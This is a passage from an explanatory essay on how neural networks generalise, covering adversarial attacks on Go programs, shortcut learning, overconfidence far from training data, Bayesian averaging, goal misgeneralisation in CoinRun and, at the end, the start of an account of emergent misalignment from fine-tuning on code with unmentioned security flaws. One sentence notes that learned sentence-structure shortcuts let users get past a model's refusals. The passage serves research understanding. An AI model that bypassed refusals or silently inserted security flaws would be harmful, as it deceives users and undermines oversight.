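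Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, in which every part of the board can influence every other part within a single layer, entirely on its own games. They estimated that it was slightly superhuman at 65,536 visits, yet it lost 78% of games at that setting to an adversary trained against it. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The attack is less impressive here than against KataGo, because the transformer had far less training than KataGo and the adversary used more than four times as much computation in total as the transformer's training. The result is still good evidence that convolution isn't the sole cause. A much deeper transformer might do better, but this one misjudged a ring even on an 11-by-11 board.

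### Would more search or broader training help?

More search does help the defending program. The table shows how often several adversaries, each using 600 visits per move, won as the defender searched more.

| Defending program | Adversary | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
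| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last in the series | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New cyclic | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |

The figure for 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be between 58% and 84%. At that setting, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

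The selection formula suggests why extra search can be slow to correct a mistake. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, the network gives a bad move a probability of 0.9 and a value of 0.95, and it gives the right move a probability of 0.001 and an initial value of 0.8. If the bad move's estimated value stays at 0.95, the search won't try the right move until after about 24,000 visits. It then has to explore far enough for the network's estimates to improve, which with rings may happen only just before the capture. An unlimited search would eventually find the answer, but the flawed network's estimates determine which moves a limited search explores.

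Broader training is more promising, because defending against any fixed attack takes relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days, compared with 5,114 for finding the attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest that generating attacks faster, or training against a varied population of opponents, might eventually cover enough kinds of ring. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MAESTRO, which chooses opponents and environments together to make training harder. Broader training could work, but it would have to cover a very large space of positions unless the network also learned a more general rule.

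More self-play training alone seems unlikely to fix this weakness. Tseng and colleagues' transformer became more vulnerable to the cyclic attack as it grew stronger through self-play, and so did a small convolutional network trained for comparison. Their results cover networks only up to May 2024, and they didn't attack the larger ones that KataGo had just begun to release.

### Correct chess moves that the network overrides

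A network can compute the right move and still play a wrong one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program that also learns from self-play. They modified an existing method to find which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers.

They collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which an earlier layer chose the winning move but the final output was a different move. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. With 15 layers, some correct answers could appear by luck, so they kept only puzzles where the network found the rest of the solution once given the first move. They also showed that the network contained information about later moves in the solution, and that this information affected the probability the network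 gave to the right move.

Later layers tended to favour safer play. When the researchers altered the activity of one late layer to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. This supports their view that a bias towards safer play had overridden the solution, but the evidence is ambiguous. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than restore discarded answers. Puzzles often reward bold moves, and the change probably made the network favour such moves in general.

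The override usually improves play. In a tournament between the layers, the final output had a rating of 2268, against 1670 for the layer before it. The training objective also favours the winning move in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93% of its visits on that move, so the network would have learned to play it if such positions had come up in training. With enough search, the full program also finds these moves.

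The study concerns puzzles, with no opponent looking for weaknesses, and its causal tests used one network, so it doesn't establish that KataGo detects the danger to a ring but fails to act on it. It does give an example of how a preference that helps in most games can cause a blunder in a rare position, even when the network has the information to avoid it.

### Unlimited computation and the right move

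Every game of Go must end, because no board position may occur twice. A player with unlimited computation could therefore use the exhaustive search that Shannon described for chess, working backwards from the endings. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if no move does. Applying this rule to every sequence of play gives the right move in every position, without any training data. Such a player would never turn a won game into a lost one, so an ideal learner that knows the rules avoids this failure.

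The calculation is far beyond any computer, since Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) classifies the game as complete for exponential space, for boards of any size and with a compact description of the positions that have already occurred. No method can therefore solve every case using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This result has little bearing on a particular position on an ordinary board, and the moves that KataGo misses are easy ones. KataGo fails because it can't search to the end of the game and has to rely on a learned estimate, which is wrong about rings. Amateurs can't search to the end either, but they have learned a better rule for judging them.

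The answer is less certain for an ideal learner that sees only records of KataGo's self-play and has to predict who wins. Rings are rare in those records, so the learner could make many mistakes about them without exceeding the error bound. It would probably infer the rule for captures, because the rule applies in every game and an exception for rings would require a longer program. But two copies of KataGo may both misplay a ring, so even a perfect prediction of which copy wins could be a poor guide to the right move. No theorem guarantees that this learner would play well against the cyclic attack. However, KataGo's search already uses the rules of Go, so an ideal learner that also knows them is a fairer comparison.

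## Shortcut learning on spurious features

A classifier can do well in training by using evidence that isn't useful elsewhere. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. Most of the scans came from the hospital systems of Mount Sinai, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They scored each network by the chance that it ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

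A network trained to detect pneumonia on scans from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new scans from the two hospitals combined. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH scans alone, about the same as networks trained at just one of the hospitals. Most of the extra score came from telling the hospitals apart. About 91% of the pneumonia scans came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of the other scans did, so a rule that ranks scans by hospital alone scores 0.861. Another network identified the hospital correctly for over 99.9% of the scans.

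At a third hospital system, in Indiana, the first network scored 0.815. This was well below 0.931 but no worse than the scores there of the networks each trained at a single hospital (0.725 and 0.756), though Indiana had only 39 pneumonia scans. The clearest harm in this case was that a test score made the network look much better at diagnosis than it was.

Marks that reveal the hospital are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in training data but not under the conditions that matter. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler example. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions, and when the shapes appeared elsewhere, its accuracy fell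 to chance. They point out that nothing in the training pictures indicates that shape is the intended rule. A test on pictures with the same arrangement can't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works on those too.

### Which feature training strengthens first

Gradient descent makes its largest changes to the parameters that affect the loss most, so if two features predict the label, it first strengthens the one that lowers the loss fastest. Once that feature gives the right answer on most examples, the loss on those examples is small, and so are the gradients that would strengthen the other feature.

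*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that shortcut learning can happen even when another feature determines the label completely, so the shortcut adds no information. Each example consisted of 300 numbers. One number, the stable feature, always equalled the label, which was 1 or −1. Another, the shortcut, was 10 or −10, and its sign matched the label 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise.

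Suppose a linear classifier starts with every weight at zero. Its first training step changes each weight in proportion to the average of the feature multiplied by the label. That average is 1 for the stable feature and $0.9\times10-0.1\times10=8$ for the shortcut, so the shortcut's weight grows eight times as fast. The shortcut's values are also ten times as large, so its effect on the output grows 80 times as fast.

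About 100 of the 1,000 training examples contradicted the shortcut. The classifier could have classified them correctly using the stable feature, but it mostly used combinations of noise that happened to match their labels. It got every training example right, with a loss of about a billionth. On test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, the classifier was right less than 40% of the time.

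Longer training doesn't fix this. When a linear classifier can get every training example right, continued training moves its weights towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that still gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Reaching a score of 1 takes a weight of 1 on the stable feature but only 0.1 on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut if the exceptions are few enough, the noise features numerous enough and the shortcut's scale large enough. They saw the same behaviour in neural networks. Penalising scores that rise too far above a threshold was a partial remedy. It stops examples that fit the shortcut from getting much higher scores than the exceptions, and it reduced reliance on shortcuts in several vision and language tasks.

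### Simple features and available features

Puli and colleagues gave the shortcut its large scale by hand. In real data, what makes one feature easier to learn than another?

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between the classes. In one dataset, a simple feature needed one straight piece and each of many complex features needed several. Any one of the features was enough to classify every example, but the trained networks used only the simple one. When the researchers scrambled all the complex features, the networks' rankings of the examples stayed the same, even with 249 complex features. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them when the simple one was absent.

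In a version with images, Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above each photograph of a car and a 1 above each photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, so they stayed just as confident when it didn't match the vehicle.

The preference can also lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In another dataset, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and every complex feature was always right. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95%. This goes beyond the bias of random parameters towards simple functions, because training did not find a better rule that was available.

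These datasets are artificial, and it is hard to say what counts as a feature in a photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) raise this problem in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* and offer a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguished how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they called availability. They compared each network with the Bayes-optimal classifier to separate the network's bias from reasonable use of the evidence. In their artificial data, one feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as large in the input. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks.

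In images, a feature that covers more pixels is more available, which may explain why backgrounds are common shortcuts. Hermann and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became a better predictor, the network's accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell far more than the optimal classifier's would. Accuracy recovered when they made the bird larger or removed the background's colour.

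Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks have no bias towards available features. Their theorem concerns an idealised network fitted to the whole distribution, so it need not contradict the result for Puli and colleagues' linear classifier, which was trained on a limited sample and could use hundreds of noise features to memorise exceptions. A feature's availability may also depend partly on how well it predicts the label, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the label rises.

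### Two explanations of the same data

An ideal learner can prefer shortcuts too. Suppose every training picture shows a water bird on water or a land bird on land, and the learner considers only two rules, "label by background" and "label by bird". If the bird rule needs a program three bits longer, its prior weight is one eighth as large, so the weights are 8/9 for the background rule and 1/9 for the bird rule. Both rules fit every training picture, so the weights stay the same however many pictures the learner sees.

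Now suppose the learner sees a land bird on water. The mixture gives a probability of 8/9 to "water bird", which is wrong, and 1/9 to "land bird". A trained network, by contrast, is a single function. If it has learned the background rule, further training on the log loss pushes its confidence towards 100%, so it will give "water bird" a probability close to 1 for this bird too.

If the training set had included one correctly labelled land bird on water, the mixture would have switched from labelling by background to labelling by bird from then on. The background rule gives that label a probability of zero, so its weight would drop to zero. A larger mixture would also contain the rule "label by background, except for picture 731". Picking out one picture in 1,000 takes about ten bits, which makes this rule about seven bits longer than the bird rule, so the bird rule would still have about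 128 times its weight.

The same exception may barely affect a trained network. If Puli and colleagues' data has one exception in 1,000 examples, a classifier can give the shortcut a weight of about 0.15 and spread tiny weights over the 298 noise features to classify the exception correctly. Its squared weights add up to about 0.04, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses only the stable feature. Training moves towards the smallest weights that fit the training data, so the trained classifier relies mainly on the shortcut and will almost certainly get the next exception wrong.

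The ideal learner's advantage shrinks as the difference in program length grows. If the bird rule were 100 bits longer than the background rule, the mixture would give it a probability of about $2^{-100}$, too small to make the learner usefully uncertain. Listing exceptions to the background rule would also take fewer bits than switching to the bird rule, until there were about a dozen exceptions. Recognising a bird from pixels probably takes far more code than recognising water, so an ideal learner that had seen only these pictures could be as confidently wrong as a network.

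Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work out how this trade-off depends on the amount of data. Their ideal learner picks the rule $p$ that minimises

$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule in bits, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example needed to encode the labels with $p$ instead of the true probabilities. This learner chooses one rule, but a mixture shifts its weight at about the same points if prior weights halve with each extra bit.

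Suppose the bird rule is 200 bits longer than the background rule and saves 0.05 bits per picture, because some birds appear on the wrong background. The ideal learner switches to it after 4,000 pictures. A longer rule might also identify each picture's photographer and use the fact that some photographed mostly ducks. If that takes another 5,000 bits and saves another 0.01 bits per picture, the learner adopts it after 500,000 pictures. More data therefore first removes the crude shortcut and later adds a subtle one, which may fail on pictures by a new photographer.

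Marty and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits that also had colours and watermarks related to the label. They report that neural networks moved from one feature to the next as the theory predicts. This is evidence that networks can respond to data much as an ideal compressor does, though Puli and colleagues' classifier kept using its shortcut despite about 100 exceptions. A rule's length in the theory depends on the learner's built-in knowledge, so the agreement doesn't establish that the same rules are simple for networks and for Solomonoff induction.

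### Equal test scores and different behaviour

When several rules fit the training data equally well, the one a network learns may depend on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a classifier's accuracy on the standard test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated images. Any two classifiers disagreed on about a quarter of the ordinary test images, but on half of the images in a set that showed the same kinds of object in unusual settings.

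D'Amour and colleagues found a similar result with the language model BERT. They trained 100 versions of it to judge how similar two sentences are, and all had nearly the same test score. They then measured how strongly each version associated professions with women or men. The correlation between these associations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on gender much more than others.

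D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, and illustrate it with an epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ is how many days an infection lasts. Growth of 10% a day fits $\beta=0.2$ with $D=10$ and $\beta=0.6$ with $D=2$ equally well. About 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 1.5% in the second. The true model is among the hypotheses, but even perfect early data can't separate the two. A program that fits the model by gradient descent reports one of these peaks, depending on its starting values, whereas an exact Bayesian would report that both are possible.

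Researchers can imitate that uncertainty by training many networks and averaging their answers. D'Amour and colleagues note that such ensembles are good at recognising unfamiliar inputs. But averaging works only if the networks have learned different rules. When Shah and colleagues averaged networks trained separately on their artificial data, the ensemble still ignored every complex feature, because all its members had the same bias. A Bayesian mixture would keep some weight on the rules that gradient descent never reaches.

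### Shortcuts in large models

Large models still seem to rely on misleading cues, even though their training data is far more varied than a set of bird pictures and may contain more exceptions to those cues. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models that answer questions about images. They started from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and picked out 124 in which a misleading cue seemed responsible. For example, a person holding an umbrella in bright sunshine could lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy. For each question, they generated ten new images with the same cue. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 40.7%.

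| Model | Original images | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 31.5 | 38.1 | 78.2 |

The scores on the original images are low partly because of how Yang and colleagues selected the images. They kept only questions on which GPT-4o or one of two other models scored at least 30 points lower on generated images with the cue than on images without it. But o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer, were not used in the selection, and they still scored lower by about 30 points or more when the cue was present. The larger Llama model did better than the smaller one on ordinary questions but worse on misleading ones.

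Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference overall. It raised GPT-4o's score on the original images from 16% to 25%, but left one other model's score unchanged and slightly lowered another's. Warning the models about misleading cues raised the three scores to between 42% and 52%. Further training helped most. After training on generated images for some of the cues, a model with seven billion parameters scored 78.4% on questions with other cues, up from 35.2%. However, its overall performance fell by 14%, which suggests that the cues are usually helpful.

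These models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since appeared. The results are good evidence that scale and reasoning had not removed shortcuts by then, but weak evidence about current systems. Research on the problem has continued. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that common evaluations don't distinguish answers based on the object from answers based on its background. *PragMatch* (2026) cites an experiment in which models answered questions about diagrams better than chance with the diagrams removed.

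Text-only language models also learn shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that they associate particular sentence structures with particular subjects, and that a user can exploit this to get past a model's refusals. The paper did not test reasoning models. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes confident errors that come from accidental associations in training text and persist in larger models. A model may also learn shortcuts in reasoning, reaching the right answer without valid steps. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports some success in reducing this by giving examples that encourage these shortcuts less influence in training.

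### What an ideal learner would do

An ideal learner would also rely on the hospital marks. Suppose a scan's appearance is ten times as likely with pneumonia as without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of pneumonia is 84% if the scan comes from Mount Sinai and 11% if it comes from NIH. A learner that ignored the hospital would make worse predictions on the kind of scans it was trained on. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that similarly relied on ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink is evidence that a doctor found the lesion suspicious, so the best predictor uses it, but the ink would be missing where the network is meant to replace the doctor's judgement. Preventing this reliance would require different data or a different objective.

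An ideal learner would avoid the shortcut in Puli and colleagues' data. The stable rule, which copies one number, is about as simple as the shortcut, but using the shortcut also takes about 465 bits to specify which 100 of the 1,000 examples are exceptions. The mixture would settle on the stable feature after a few exceptions. It would also overcome the simple feature that was right 95% of the time in Shah and colleagues' experiment, given enough examples to offset the longer rule's extra length. In both cases the exceptions are common in the training distribution, so the learner can't keep getting them wrong without exceeding the error bound.

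In the stars and moons example, shape and position agree in every training picture, and no theorem determines how the ideal learner would classify a star in the wrong place. Its answer depends on whether the program that uses shape is shorter than the one that uses position, which depends on the reference machine. The ideal learner would be less confident than a network only if the two programs had similar lengths.

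Prior experience can change which rule an ideal learner prefers. A learner that can already recognise birds needs only a few more bits to state the bird rule. Similarly, an ideal learner trained on the same images and text as a large vision-language model would have seen many umbrellas on sunny days, and would need few additional bits to state the stable rule. If a model with that much experience still labels the weather rainy when an image shows a clear sky, the cause is more likely to be its training method or limited capacity than a lack of evidence in the data.

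## Behaviour outside the training distribution

A network gives an answer even for inputs that resemble nothing in its training data, because its formula turns every possible input into an output. On such inputs, some networks assign almost all the probability to one answer, while others move towards the same cautious answer for every input. The outcome depends on how the input differs from the training data.

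### How confidence grows with distance

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of almost any ReLU classifier approaches 100% as the input moves farther in almost any direction.

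Small changes to an input usually leave each unit either at zero or above it, and while that holds, every class score changes at a constant rate. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the score of class $k$ is $v_k\cdot x+a_k$ for some fixed $v_k$ and $a_k$. Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. The input moves along a straight line, which cannot return to a region it has left, because the regions are convex. There are finitely many regions, so the line eventually stays in one of them. From then on the scores are

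$$\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k ,$$

and the class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$ pulls ahead of the others in proportion to $\alpha$. The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, so the probability of that class tends to 1. With two classes and a lead of $0.5\alpha$, for example, confidence is 62% at $\alpha=1$ and 99.3% at $\alpha=10$.

Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, doesn't help here because a larger $\alpha$ cancels it out. Radial basis function networks, an older kind of model, avoid the problem. Their scores depend on how close an input is to stored training points and fall to zero far from all of them, which leaves every class equally probable.

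Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore measured the confidence of ordinary networks on unfamiliar images. They also trained networks to give every class the same probability on images of random noise, including noise that an attacker had adjusted to raise confidence. The table shows the average confidence, in per cent, of networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. When an image gives no evidence for one class over another, the confidence should be 10.

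| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| House numbers | 80.0 | 26.3 |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, a set with other classes | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Classrooms | 73.8 | 74.5 |
| Random noise | 82.5 | 10.0 |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 100.0 | 11.2 |

The remedy worked on noise and helped with house numbers, but it made no difference for photographs that looked more like the training images. The theorem also still applied, since scaling up the input could still make the networks overconfident. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead changes the network by adding a specially designed extra class, and proves that, for ReLU networks, this class dominates the original ones far from the data.

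### Drift towards a constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the opposite tendency. They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on corrupted images, drawings of familiar objects, reviews by new customers and other unfamiliar data. To measure how unusual each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the networks' outputs came to the best constant answer, which is the one that gives the lowest average training loss if the input is ignored. For a classifier, that answer is the share of each class in the training labels, so ten equally common classes get 10% each.

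A layer multiplies its input features $\phi$ by a matrix of weights $W$, then adds constants $b$, called biases. Training tends to produce weights that respond strongly only to the few directions in which the features of training inputs lie. An unfamiliar input often produces features that lie mostly outside those directions, so $W\phi$ is small, and it shrinks further in later layers. The biases then determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues fed zeros into a late layer of several networks and found that the biases alone produced an output very close to the best constant answer.

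They also proved a version of this for simplified networks with inputs of limited size. In very deep and wide networks of this kind, a layer passes on a strong signal only if its features lie close to a single direction. The experiments support the hypothesis that the features of unfamiliar inputs don't lie close to this direction, but the proof doesn't establish it.

A classifier with two features, weights of 2 and 0, and a bias of 0 can show both effects. A score of 0 means a probability of 50%. A typical training input $(1,0)$ scores 2, which is 88% confidence. The unfamiliar input $(0.1,1)$ is about the same size but points in a different direction, so it scores 0.2, or 55%. Multiplying that input by 100 raises its score to 20, which is near certainty. Hein and colleagues' theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, whereas most of Kang and colleagues' test inputs were about as large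 as the training inputs but unusual in other ways. The confidence figures in the table fit both accounts, since confidence fell on unfamiliar photographs but stayed far above 10%.

The drift towards a constant answer has exceptions. Adversarial examples moved outputs away from it, presumably because the attack searches for changes to the input that the weights respond to. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted as expected when the researchers blurred the images, but it predicted higher ages when they added speckled noise, perhaps because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles. The test on customer reviews may exaggerate the effect, because Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks are often less confident about those anyway.

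The drift is useful if the constant answer is safe. Kang and colleagues set a task that gave 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label scores $0.1\times1-0.9\times4=-3.5$ points on average. A network trained to predict the points for each option therefore drifts towards predicting −3.5 for every label and 0 for declining, and it declined more often as the inputs became stranger. An ordinary classifier almost never declined, because declining was never the correct label in its training data.

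### Bayesian averaging on corrupted images

Bayesian averaging can be less accurate than an ordinary network on inputs unlike the training data. One might expect it to help, because networks that fit the training data equally well may disagree about a strange input. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) investigated an example in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. A Bayesian neural network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was over five percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network on normal CIFAR-10 images. On the most heavily pixelated versions of those images, the Bayesian network was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

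In the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, some pixels near the border are black in every image. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weights attached to it do not affect any training prediction. Bayes' rule changes the probability of a parameter setting only if the data bear on it. After training, these weights therefore still have exactly their prior distribution, and each sampled network has random values for them.

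Suppose there are 100 such pixels and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. If a corruption turns all these pixels white, with the value 1, each unit in the first layer of a sampled network receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of 1. These inputs don't cancel when we average the networks' outputs, because each unit has already replaced negative totals with zero. The training of an ordinary network, however, usually includes a penalty on large weights. This penalty shrinks any weight that doesn't help with the training data to about zero, so the network ignores these pixels.

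The same thing happens with any weighted sum of pixels that is constant across the training data. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to MNIST digits along the 50 directions in which training images vary least. The ordinary network was very robust to this noise and the Bayesian one was not. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally. Convolutional Bayesian networks have a similar weakness, because some combinations of pixels within small image patches also never change. When Izmailov and colleagues applied networks trained on MNIST to photographs of house numbers, the convolutional Bayesian networks were almost 20 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network.

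Training ten networks separately and averaging their predictions worked better than the more exact Bayesian method on most corruptions, because each network had learned to ignore directions along which the training images hardly vary. A new prior that makes large weights improbable along these directions removed much of the Bayesian networks' disadvantage, but not all of it. The experiments used small networks because accurate sampling takes so much computation.

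I don't think this counts against Bayes' rule. (The prior treated border pixels as just as likely to matter as any others, and the data never corrected it.)

 

The failure comes from the prior over weights, which is very different from Solomonoff's. A program that ignores the border is shorter than one that assigns a specific effect to each border pixel, so an ideal learner with a simplicity prior would probably ignore the border. No theorem guarantees this, because the training data contain no bright border pixels.

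### When every hypothesis is wrong

Izmailov and colleagues distinguish their result from misspecification, because the Bayesian network's hypotheses included the ordinary network's parameters, which worked well. In their case the data ruled out too few hypotheses, whereas under misspecification a learner can become confident in a wrong one.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 90% of the time or 10% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about eight, so the learner favours one hypothesis by about 43 million to one. Both hypotheses are equally wrong, and more tosses usually make the learner more certain.

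Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 that a Bayesian learner with a misspecified model can predict badly even when the best available prediction rule is among its hypotheses. Their learner fitted curves to points by averaging over polynomials of many degrees, and assumed equal noise everywhere. In the data, about half the points were noisy and the rest lay exactly at the origin. The best curve was a flat line, which the learner could represent, but with 100 points its average was a wiggly curve that predicted new points badly. Without the points at the origin, the same method worked well.

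The wiggly curves all pass close to the origin and spread out elsewhere. Averaging them gives a prediction that is precise at the origin and vague away from it, which matches the uneven noise better than any single hypothesis does. Its log loss is therefore good, consistent with the guarantee that a mixture's log loss is never much worse than that of its best hypothesis. But the middle of the prediction is a poor forecast. Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to have the learner update more slowly than Bayes' rule requires.

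Solomonoff induction includes hypotheses with uneven noise, so it would avoid this failure given enough data. Bayesian neural networks have a much narrower set of hypotheses and can still fail this way.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict its training data very well without learning the rule behind them. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by training a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect.

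The researchers then trained the transformer further on a different task, predicting the force on a planet. A network that had based its earlier predictions on Newton's law should learn this easily, since the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them. The transformer predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that described its predictions, they got a strange expression unlike Newton's, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

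If the time steps are short, one can predict a planet's next position quite accurately without Newton's law, by continuing the curve through its last few positions. The network may have learned many local rules of this kind. It may instead have contained something closer to Newton's law that the further training failed to use, so the experiment is better evidence about how the network generalises than about everything it represents.

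An ideal learner should do better. Suppose a program that simulates orbits with Newton's law takes 2,000 bits, and the training data contain 20 billion symbols. A patchwork of local rules could save at most 2,000 bits by being shorter. If it lost a millionth of a bit more per symbol, it would fall behind by 20,000 bits on the data, so the mixture would give it almost no weight. The mixture might not settle on Newton's law, however, if other rules predict the same positions. If the planets barely affect one another, each follows an ellipse, and a program based on ellipses would fit as well as one based on forces. The mixture would keep some weight on both, and a few examples of forces would probably be enough to identify Newton's law.

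A researcher who assumed that networks share Solomonoff's simplicity prior would therefore have made the wrong prediction here, as they would have for the transformers that failed on long sequences.

### An agent that pursues the wrong goal

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported a related failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding successful behaviour. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right end.

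When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Its abilities carried over to the new levels, but it no longer pursued the goal the researchers intended. In another game, an agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Keys were scarce in training, and in levels with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use.

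A simplicity prior could have predicted the result in CoinRun. "Go right" is a shorter instruction than "find the coin", which requires a description of what a coin looks like, and both earn full reward in every training level. The keys result is less clear, because neither goal is obviously simpler. The better explanation there is that collecting keys was nearly always useful in training.

An ideal agent need not behave the same way, even if it has the same preference for simplicity. It might give a probability of 99% to "the reward is at the end" and 1% to "the reward is the coin". If the coin is on its path, touching it takes almost no extra effort, so an agent that maximises expected reward will touch it and then continue to the end if nothing happens. Training a policy only to go right does not teach it to do this.

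Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. An ideal learner would respond to such exceptions too. Specifying which 2,000 of 100,000 levels are exceptions takes about 14,000 bits, so the learner would switch to treating the coin as the goal if describing a coin took fewer extra bits than that.

### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

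Developers often fine-tune a finished language model, training it further on a small set of examples to adapt it to a task. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far outside the task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains a security flaw without mentioning it. None of the examples discussed ethics or AI.

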